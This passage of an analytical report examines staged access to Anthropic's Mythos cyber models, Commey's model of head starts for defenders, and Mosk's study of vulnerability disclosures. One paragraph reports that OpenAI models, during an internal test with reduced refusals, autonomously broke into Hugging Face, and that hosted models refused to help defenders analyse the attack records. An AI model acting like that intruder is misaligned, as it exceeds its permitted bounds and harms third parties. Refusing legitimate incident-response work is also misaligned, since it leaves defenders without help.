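Membership of the cyber programme does not loosen the safeguards on biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for those, which IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes as an invitation-only way for vetted researchers to seek weaker safeguards. Biology may justify a more restrictive scheme because a new pathogen might take far longer to counter than a software flaw, which a company can fix by sending a patch to every user.

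OpenAI has a scheme called Daybreak for its own cybersecurity model, which CNBC likens to Glasswing.

### Who gets access, by country and kind of user

All the organisations that Anthropic named at Glasswing's launch were American or based in the United States. The June expansion brought in more foreign members. *BT takes shelter under Anthropic's Glasswing* (Baldock, 2026) reported on 9 June that the telecommunications company BT had become the first British company to join. Fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, also received Mythos Preview, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the Indian organisations disclosed their names. The Indian technology ministry and the industry association Nasscom had held meetings to seek access some weeks earlier.

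The newspaper lists new members in 13 other countries. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America. Choosing partners by how many people depend on them favours countries with large technology suppliers. A small country's water company might be just as exposed to attack but serve too few people to qualify.

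The export controls arrived three days after BT's announcement. They named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so their terms did not cover the older model that BT and the Indian members had just received. But they showed foreign partners that the US government could cut off a newer model overnight. India had also sought "sovereign hosting" of Anthropic's models, but running them on computers in India would not have protected Indian users from these controls, which applied everywhere outside the United States. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, American organisations were the first to get it back. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the international partners.

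Universities are less central than in 2019, when all four of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners were academic institutions. A university can apply to the Cyber Verification Program as an organisation, and a researcher can apply alone for Defense Access. This access is enough for analysing malicious software or checking a reported flaw. Studying how well a Mythos model develops exploits requires the Red Team tier, for which Anthropic asks applicants to provide the credentials of corporate and government testing teams. A computer science department that has published good research but runs no such team would probably struggle to qualify.

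Volunteers who maintain open-source software can also apply for Defense Access as individuals, although not on Anthropic's free plan. Those on the cheapest paid plan must buy usage credits to run a Mythos model. An unpaid maintainer of a widely used program would therefore spend their own money to find its flaws, unless they got help through Glasswing's separate programme for maintainers.

In June, Anthropic made a different offer to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Hoodline (2026) reports that it offered up to $15 million in credits for using Claude to find and fix flaws, along with weekly training, and that California and Texas had already joined. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, and the full $15 million would cover 150 awards of that size. The training may matter as much as the credits, because many small public bodies have nobody who knows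 how to check and fix the flaws a model finds.

### The November pause

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 was already on sale. Anthropic had set a similar condition for Mythos-class models in April, and decided nine weeks later that it had met that condition.

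The pause applies to general release, so vetted users could still receive the next model while the public waits. Their head start would then last until the filters improve, whether or not the partners have finished their repairs. The checks on those users would also matter more, because Anthropic considers the filters that protect the public version inadequate. Other developers are still releasing models, however, so an applicant whom Anthropic turns away may find a substitute before the pause ends.

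## July 2026: a model of when a head start for defenders helps

Anthropic's November pause could give vetted users a head start with no fixed end. A head start makes people safer only if partners put protection in place before attackers get the same capability elsewhere. Defenders the developer left out are looking for that capability too. In July 2026, Daniel Commey modelled this race mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which he revised in October.

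### Three groups and four policies

Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunists misuse a model only when it is easy to get. Scattered defenders, including small utilities and open-source maintainers, may have few ways of getting a substitute.

A developer that has already trained an AI model chooses one of four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, or give it to selected partners for a fixed period, the window, and then publish it. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with hardly any. If the developer restricts access, attackers and excluded defenders each decide how much effort to spend on finding a substitute. Whoever values the capability more, or has better ways around the restriction, finds one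 sooner.

Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms over time, discounting later years. He then subtracts a one-off loss for anything irreversible, such as the spread of weights that the developer cannot recall. Harm rises as attackers' capability outgrows defenders', and a large gap does disproportionate damage. He counts misuse by opportunists separately.

### Who finds a substitute first

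The results below need five symbols. The values are Commey's illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute | 0.95 a year |
| d | Rate at which excluded defenders find a substitute | 0.70 a year |
| m | Rate at which partners deploy protection | 2.50 a year |
| t | Length of the window in years | The developer chooses |
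| r | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 a year |

Commey assumes that a search is equally likely to succeed in any week, however long it has already lasted. The chance that attackers still lack a substitute after t years is then exp(−st), where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Attackers wait an average of 1/s, or about 1.05 years, compared with 1.43 years for excluded defenders.

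When there are several separate ways to get a substitute for the model, their rates add up. Suppose attackers could steal the model at a rate of 0.30 a year, build their own at 0.15 and get a rival's at 0.50, for a total of 0.95. Security that ruled out theft would cut the total to 0.65, and attackers would then get a substitute more slowly than excluded defenders.

Commey's first result compares how much access attackers and excluded defenders get under restriction. If attackers get a substitute at time T and keep it, their access from then on is worth exp(−rT)/r in discounted years. Averaging over T gives s/(r(s + r)), and the same calculation for excluded defenders gives d/(r(d + r)). Since s/(s + r) equals 1 − r/(s + r), it grows with s, so attackers get more access exactly when s is larger than d. With Commey's values, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and excluded defenders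 get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

Withholding a model therefore gives attackers an access advantage over excluded defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster than those defenders do. This result does not apply to partners, who have the model from the start.

### What release would add after a year

A developer may care more about a particular date, such as one year from now. Publishing the model today would give everyone access by then, but it would add nothing for people who would have found a substitute by that date if the model had been withheld. The average gain from release is therefore the full gain from the model multiplied by the chance that a person would otherwise still lack a substitute on that date.

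The chance that sophisticated attackers still lack access at release is exp(−0.95), so release adds about 39% of the full gain for them. Excluded defenders are more likely to still lack access, with a chance of exp(−0.70), so release adds about 50% for them.

This assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides. If it is over 28% more useful to attackers, release adds more to their capability than to defenders'. Which side gains more also depends on how quickly each side finds substitutes. In one of Commey's counterexamples, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and release gives attackers 82% of their full gain but defenders only 22% of theirs. People who argue for withholding usually have this situation in mind.

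Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. A developer could be right that release helps defenders more than it helps foreign spies, and still do harm by enabling thousands of petty criminals.

### Can partners finish in time?

To succeed, partners must deploy a repair or another mitigation before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model.

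Take any moment u during the window. Partners finish around then with probability density m × exp(−mu), and attackers still lack a substitute with probability exp(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from 0 to t gives

chance of success = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t)),

which matches Commey's fifth proposition. The first factor is the partners' chance of beating the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before it closes.

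With s at 0.95 and a window of six months, partners who need six months on average to deploy (m = 2) succeed about 52% of the time. Partners who need two months (m = 6) succeed about 84% of the time. The formula gives these chances for other combinations:

| Average time to deploy | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
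| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 2 months | 71% | 84% | 86% | 86% |

Partners who deploy in two months do better with a three-month window than partners who take six months do with unlimited time. Halving the deployment time always helps more than doubling the window, because a longer window also gives attackers more time to search. For the slower partners in the example, doubling the window raises the chance from 52% to 64%, while halving the deployment time raises it to 74%.

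In a more extreme case, partners take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one succeeds only slightly more often. Commey concludes that a developer should tie early access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not deploy them alone. For open-source software, where repairs were the bottleneck in Project Glasswing, paying maintainers may therefore improve safety more than a longer delay would.

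### How soon substitutes appear

Nobody has measured s, but tests of published models give some idea of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in July 2026 the best models with downloadable weights matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

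According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Chinese model whose weights came out in November performed about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, which was released in June. The gap was about five months, a little less than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast for rivals to Mythos Preview.

If attackers wait six months on average, s is 2 instead of 0.95. The chances for a six-month window then fall from 52% to 43% for the slower partners and from 84% to 74% for the faster ones. These figures are rough because, as Commey warns, a gap between release dates is not the same as an attacker's waiting time. A spy agency might steal a model long before anyone publishes an equivalent, and a small criminal group might be unable to run one that is free to download. Moonshot, which developed the earlier Kimi K3, recommended running it on at least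 64 specialised chips.

Published substitutes also weaken the first result. Attackers and excluded defenders can download the same file on the same day, so s and d would be nearly equal if downloading were the main route. Attackers would then keep an advantage only through theft, better hardware or greater skill at using the model.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives a reason to doubt that s stays constant. The cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls steeply after someone first reaches it. A substitute would then be unlikely in the first weeks and increasingly likely later, which makes the early part of a head start the most valuable. She calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and thinks it begins once people can clearly forecast the capability, so defenders can start preparing before a developer has a model to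 share. Much of this preparation, such as planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, needs no access to the model.

### Which policy scores best

Commey compared the four policies at his starting values, and then at 2,048 combinations of values spread across ranges he had chosen. The July version gave these results:

| Policy | Score at the starting values | Combinations in which it scored best |
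|---|---|---|
| Partners first, then weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 32.1% |
| Weights at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.8% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 15.9% |
| Weights at once, with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 8.2% |

The units are arbitrary, so only the order of the policies is meaningful, and the top two are close. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access won in about 6% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and about 30% when he widened them. The October revision also varied the benefits of each policy, and he concluded that these benefits and the permanent losses affect the ranking as much as the speed of substitution does.

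The winning window at the starting values lasts 1.72 years, which is compatible with the advice to favour speed because partners gain little after the first year. By the formula above, they succeed 70% of the time with one year and 72% with 1.72 years. Most of the benefit of the extra months must therefore come from postponing the permanent losses and the opportunists' misuse. A long window can be worthwhile even after partners have finished, although it then works as ordinary withholding rather than as a head start.

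Controlled access does best when opportunists are the main danger. It won in under 1% of the combinations in the quartile with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quartile with the most.

In a simplified version, where harm grows in proportion to capability, Commey also finds a tipping point. As s rises, controlled access prevents less harm, while the harm from publishing stays the same, so above some value of s publishing becomes the better policy. Suppose that if attackers could never find a substitute, publishing would be worse than control by 60% of all the harm that attackers with the model could do. The tipping point is then r × 0.6/0.4, or 0.525 a year, which means an average wait of 1.9 years for a substitute. If opportunists would do enough damage, there is no tipping point, and control is better however quickly the sophisticated attackers catch up.

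These scores measure the public's interest, which may differ from the developer's. Controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it improves security, and publishing can attract users even when misuse harms other people.

### Assumptions that favour the head start

The window formula treats the partners as one representative defender, whose protection works and reaches everyone at once. In practice, partners maintain only some of the software attackers might target. If they cover 40% of it, the other 60% lacks their protection, even with an 84% chance of success.

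The formula also assumes that partners never leak the model. A leak is another way to get the capability, so its rate adds to s. Fifty partners who each hold the weights and leak them at a rate of 2% a year would add 1.0 to s, roughly doubling it. The chance of success for partners who deploy in six months would then fall from 52% to 44%. Hosted access avoids most of this risk.

Rates are constant in the model for partners as well as attackers, which allows some repairs to finish almost immediately. The formula therefore gives a three-month window a 35% chance of success, but the chance would be zero if every repair took exactly six months.

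Commey assumes that the times are independent, which rules out events that speed up several groups at once, such as the publication of a strong rival model. Commey also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. But a substitute model may be able to find flaws but unable to carry out an attack alone.

Even official access can be inadequate. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, whose staff then tried to analyse records of the attack with leading hosted models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later reported that its own models had caused the intrusion during an internal test in which they ran with fewer refusals. The defenders were therefore working with more restricted models than the attacker. Commey suggests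 that incident responders arrange an emergency mode with the provider in advance, or have a tested model of their own ready.

He does not claim to show which policy suits any real model. That would require knowing how long attackers and excluded defenders take to find substitutes, how long partners take to turn access into working protection, how many new attackers release would create, how much a wider group of defenders would contribute, and how often safeguards would block their work. Data on outcomes are only starting to appear. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) finds no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws that Glasswing's partners disclosed.

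### The same race, week by week

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, models individual software flaws in weekly rounds. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. Once the patch is out, an attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw.

Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model in use. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 26% chance each week of producing an exploit, compared with 14% with Claude Opus 4.6. A step with a 26% chance takes 1/0.26 weeks on average, or about 3.8. Adding up the steps for one flaw gives these averages:

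| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the better model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks, but giving it only to defenders puts them a week and a half ahead. Landolt and colleagues find the same pattern in the full game, where moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defenders' welfare.

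For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best head start in the game is 24 weeks. This is a weak basis for criticising Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 to the public after nine weeks, because the best head start with one flaw is only 12 weeks and both results depend on an assumed cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues chose that cost from the range in which a limited head start beats both immediate release and indefinite withholding. The weekly chances are estimates by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, based on test results for each model.

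The conclusion that some head start helps is more robust than any conclusion about how long it should be. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, giving defenders the model first was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of models they compared. The chances of writing and testing a patch affected the defenders' welfare most, which supports Commey's emphasis on deployment speed.

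However, attackers in this game get the new model only when the developer publishes it. If they find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, the chance that they go 168 days without one is about 65%. If finding one takes six months on average, the chance is about 40%. Defenders may therefore lose their head start well before the developer publishes the model.

### When there is no patch

Both analyses suit software, because developers can usually repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask more broadly when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it, and it helps defenders a lot if they lacked the knowledge, many of them will work on a solution, and an effective solution exists that is easy to spread.

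Software flaws do well on the last two conditions, since a patch may take only weeks to write and can install automatically over the internet. Mechanical locks do badly on them. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. A centrifuge design helps someone make a nuclear bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

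Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much misuse of AI resembles the lock more than the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no company can patch that habit. In Commey's formula, m would be close to zero, and so would the partners' chance of success, however long the window. Success with Mythos Preview would therefore be weak evidence of whether a head start helps against machine-written propaganda.

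On this account, publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Commey's opportunists fall within it if they can run the model, and published weights particularly help people who cannot afford to train one.

Commey counts a competitor's coming release as part of s, which weakens the case for withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe instead think a researcher should ignore the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing and ask what decision the whole field should make. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, their forecasts come true and s stays high. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes sense among developers who might follow one another's example, as AI21 did with GPT-2. It offers less protection against a foreign competitor that intends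 to publish regardless, and a partner with unrepaired software has to plan for that competitor's release date.

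## November 2026: measured effects on partners, excluded firms and attackers

In Commey's model, a head start helps only if partners put repairs in place before attackers get a similar capability. In November 2026, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London published data on the first six months of Project Glasswing. He compared companies that had Claude Mythos Preview with companies that Anthropic barred from using it. The companies with access disclosed about twice as many software flaws as he would have expected without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but he could not tell from his data how many users installed the repairs.

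### Which firms Mosk compared

A publicly disclosed software flaw usually gets a number in an international register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each record lists the affected products, when the flaw became public and often who found it. Mosk collected all 176,384 records published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws in Chinese products that appeared only in China's national database.

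Mosk counted 13 firms as having access: Glasswing's 11 launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had refused to serve companies majority-owned from China since September 2025, so none of them could join partway through. He also tried adding Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but the nine he could use had only ten flaws between them in the period, and adding them did not change the result.

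As a check, he compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. He ended this comparison in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have been among the roughly 150 unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted on 2 June.

Economists call his method difference-in-differences. Suppose a partner published 30 flaws per month before the launch and 72 per month after it, while a comparison firm went from 5 to 6, a 20% rise. If the partner's count would also have risen by 20% without the model, it would have reached 36. The method therefore estimates that access doubled the partner's monthly count, from 36 to 72. Partners can be much larger than the comparison firms because the method compares percentage growth. However, it assumes that both groups' counts would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

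### How much disclosures rose

From October 2025 to September 2026, the partners' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. Each partner had been publishing an average of 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more a month. Disclosures of flaws that could do above-average damage rose by about 150% (95% range roughly 66% to 278%), or 23 more per firm each month.

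The model found hard flaws as well as easy ones. AI is best at finding memory errors, because a crash confirms that the error is real. The number of these errors roughly doubled, but so did the number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on a user's permissions. Partners do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months hardly changed.

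The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The ranges below follow from Mosk's standard errors:

| Comparison | Estimated change in partners' disclosures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Chinese firms, giving large publishers more weight | +211% | +75% to +454% |
| Chinese firms, separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
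| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch came a year earlier | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The main estimate gives every firm's growth the same weight, so it understates the rise in the total. Google's count rose from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592. Leaving Google out lowers the main estimate to about 100%.

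The Opus 4.6 estimate is lower because Anthropic bars Chinese firms from all its models, including Opus 4.6, which it released to the public in February. Some of the 120% may therefore come from access to Anthropic's ordinary products. But the Opus 4.6 estimate probably understates the effect of Mythos Preview, because it attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6 even though partners were already using Mythos Preview by then.

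### Are the groups comparable?

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. They have large security teams and might have adopted AI tools early anyway. If they had been adopting these tools gradually, their disclosures should have risen relative to those of Chinese firms before the launch. Mosk found no clear sign of this, and he found no effect when he tested a false launch date a year earlier. When he allowed for a separate long-term trend among the partners, the estimated increase was still about 99%.

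These checks cannot rule out the effects of other changes that began in spring 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger public models in April, which Chinese firms also could not use. Most of the 26 large non-Chinese firms could use them, so the 40% estimate is the best guide to what Mythos Preview added to tools that a rich company could already buy. The 120% estimate measures the broader advantage over firms excluded from all American models.

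The 40% figure is probably too low, though. It covers only April and May, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller than it was later in the summer. At least one of the 26 firms in Mosk's comparison group, Cloudflare, also had the model. It had published its experience of using Mythos Preview under Glasswing, as described in Security MEA's *Cloudflare Highlights Emerging Risks and Realities of Frontier AI Models*. Cloudflare discloses too few flaws to change the figure much by itself, but Anthropic did not name most of the 40-odd other organisations that got the model at launch, and more of them may be in the group.

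The Chinese group has a different weakness because its firms are an odd comparison for Microsoft. The router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK account for a large share of the group's published flaws, and most of the 267 firms publish none in a typical month. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimate fell to about 90%.

Disclosure rules also differ in China, which since 2021 has required software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. This does not bias the comparison as long as the rules stay the same. If officials had tightened them around April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the partners' growth would have looked larger by comparison. But Mosk found that disclosures rose after the launch. Chinese makers themselves published 62 flaws a month, up from 46, and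 organisations that do not need the maker's cooperation published 123, up from 99. He acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that officials kept out of every database.

### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI's monthly count of serious flaws at 21 large organisations, which has no comparison group, kept rising after May, to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the Mythos Preview announcement was about 490. The first version of the count, in early July, put June at more than 3.5 times the previous record. Later corrections to severity ratings raised the 2025 totals and lowered that ratio to slightly over three.

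This supports Mosk's finding of a large change, but it is not independent evidence because both counts use CVE records. The 21 organisations include several that were not launch partners. One of these, Oracle, published 28 flaws per month before the launch and 719 per month from June to September, according to Mosk's figures. It is unclear whether Oracle had Mythos Preview by then. Oracle also issues many of its fixes in quarterly batches, which makes a single month such as July hard to interpret.

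Figures for individual products show that the rise began earlier. Cyber Daily (2026) reported that Google's Chrome browser had 194 disclosed flaws in all of 2025 and 378 by mid-May 2026. Mozilla fixed 76 security bugs in Firefox in March and 423 in April.

### Who found the extra flaws

If Mythos Preview caused the increase, the partners' own staff should have found many of the extra flaws. Their finds did rise eightfold, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that access produced new discoveries. But outsiders contributed more to the total increase:

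| Who found the flaw | Per partner each month, before | After | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | 4 | 32 | 32% |
| Outside people and organisations | 18 | 54 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 | 26% |

Companies often do not credit their own employees, so many of the unknown finders were probably staff. Some outsiders may have worked for another partner and used the model there. But the number of flaws found by individuals with no stated employer tripled, and these people are unlikely to have had access to Mythos Preview. Most of the increase in flaws found by outsiders came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Many of these newcomers may have been using public AI models, although Mosk does not test this.

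The 120% estimate removes some of this growth, because outsiders also reported more flaws in Chinese products, but it cannot remove growth specific to the partners. Someone who had just started looking for flaws with a public model would naturally try Chrome or Windows, where finding one brings more money and prestige than finding one in a cheap router. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from newcomers rather than partner access.

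### What happened to independent researchers

Outside researchers who look for bug bounties now competed with in-house teams that had a stronger model. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who did not work for a partner and had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. He measured how much of each researcher's 2024 work concerned partners' products, then compared specialists in those products with specialists in Chinese products.

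After the launch, researchers who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than the comparison would predict. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies. They were as likely as before to be credited with at least one flaw in a given month, so they seem to have changed where they searched instead of giving up. Mosk suggests this spread some of Glasswing's benefit to software its partners don't make.

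These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% range is 7% to 80% for the fall and 1.1 to 5.3 times for the rise elsewhere. The affected researchers' reports on partners' code had also been drifting down during 2025. Mosk thinks this may partly reflect how he selected them, since people who had an unusually good 2024 would tend to return to normal afterwards. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on partners' code, the estimated loss was only about one flaw per researcher every two years, because most are rarely credited with any.

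The 57% is also a relative figure. The number of flaws in partners' products with at least one outside finder from the 2024 group roughly doubled, so established researchers as a whole did not abandon that code. The specialists' finds fell relative to those of other researchers, and newcomers' finds grew even faster than the established group's. Competition from newcomers with public AI tools or from the partners' own teams could have pushed specialists elsewhere, and Mosk's data do not separate the two.

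### Did attackers use the new flaws?

Mosk checked whether attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures by comparing the partners' flaws with two catalogues of known attacks, one kept by the American cyberdefence agency CISA and the other by the security company VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, with a 95% range of about 0.1 to 1.8 points. The estimate rests on very few attacks, as the catalogues for the study year recorded attackers exploiting only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the partners'. Attacks on Chinese products also become known much later, typically 175 days after publication. Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the one-month fall was not statistically significant, but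 the three-month share fell by 1.2 points from 1.9%. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Before the launch, the partners together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited roughly 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to about 570, and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%. Mosk found much the same pattern, with the number of exploited flaws staying at about 6.5 a month.

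The additional flaws may have been useful to attackers, since a widely used scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. The number of partners' flaws with public attack code also rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers may already have had as many flaws as they could use, because writing and running an attack takes effort.

The count is too small to show that nothing changed. Mosk's standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of 38% in the number of vulnerabilities exploited within three months. For exploitation within one month, they do not rule out even a doubling. Some partners also run teams that detect attacks, so the catalogues depend partly on the companies under study, although CISA's catalogue alone gave a similar result.

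The strongest evidence for a successful head start would be a fall in zero-day attacks, in which attackers use a flaw before the software's maker has disclosed it. If partners were finding flaws first, attackers should gradually run out of secret ones. The number of partners' flaws that attackers were already using at publication did not change. Their share of all the flaws partners published fell by 60% to 70%, but a company lowers this share whenever it finds hundreds of flaws by scanning its code, because nobody was attacking most of them. Mosk expects any real fall to take longer, since attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch. Partners have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

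VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) separately counts 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, mostly in open-source software. By 9 November, attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. The number would be equally unsurprising if maintainers had fixed dangerous flaws in time, so it cannot show which explanation is correct on its own.

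### Fast vendors and overloaded volunteers

Mosk measured repair times in two ways. The first used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, reports them to software makers and records the date of each report. Before the launch, partners typically took about 110 days to fix these flaws. Afterwards they were, if anything, faster, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also checked how quickly organisations that package Linux and other free software for users, such as Debian and Ubuntu, delivered fixes for flaws in partners' software. They still typically did so within a day of publication.

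Neither measure covers the checking and fixing that overwhelm volunteers. A company like Microsoft can assign more engineers to fixes, and Debian can often distribute a fix that others have already written.

Daniel Stenberg leads the file-transfer program curl, which depends on such volunteers. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he wrote that the project's seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes a stretch with about ten a day, roughly twenty times as many. These came from many different people and tools, so Glasswing is only one cause. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he described the main maintainers as "strained, overloaded" and announced that curl would handle reports of low and medium severity in public from 26 October. This lets more people help but gives up the secrecy that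 normally protects users until a fix is ready.

Anthropic's reports to open-source projects show a similar backlog. By 22 May the projects had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). The share fixed doubled, but the number of unfixed reports tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Some of these were recent, and others may have been false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports without an independent check.

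VulnCheck reported only 217 repairs and called it a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every repair that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products in the same article. VulnCheck's criticism of report quality has more support. Curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

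Large companies may also have a hidden backlog. Mosk's repair times include only fixed and disclosed flaws. If a vendor fixes half its reported flaws in 60 days and leaves the rest unfixed, its recorded repair time is still 60 days. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, it would take 21 months to disclose the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by late May. The comparison is loose because about 50 organisations found those flaws, but Mosk also thinks that repair may become the main limit.

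Anthropic has since offered $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can help projects sort reports and draft repairs, but they do not pay volunteers for the time spent checking both.

Users may also be slow to install finished repairs. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) reports research by the software-security company Chainguard, which attributes such delays at large companies to business priorities and fear of disrupting operations. Mosk measured how quickly partners produce protection, but Commey's model depends on how quickly it reaches the machines at risk.

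### The gap between countries

Partners roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their products, relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control imposed by a private company. He argues that if developers keep giving their best models first to selected firms in selected countries, a country's software security will depend partly on whether its companies are selected.

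Mosk measured a gap between software makers, which does not match the gap between their countries' citizens. A hospital in Shanghai that runs Windows gets Microsoft's repairs, while a family in Ohio with a Tenda router relies on a firm that could not use the model. The study also does not measure the effect on countries that Anthropic merely overlooked, because apart from the 26 large companies, it has no usable comparison with firms that were eligible for the model but did not get it, such as a small software maker in Kenya or Brazil.

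Chinese firms had AI tools of their own, and their disclosures also rose, from 157 to 193 a month. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China will have models comparable to Mythos within a year, if it does not have them already. Mosk's comparison ends in September, two months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests.

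Another fear in China is of being attacked. OODA Loop reports that the founder of the Chinese security company 360 warned of "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while China had no equivalent tool. Mosk's data can neither confirm this nor rule it out, because an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a Chinese router has no reason to register it.
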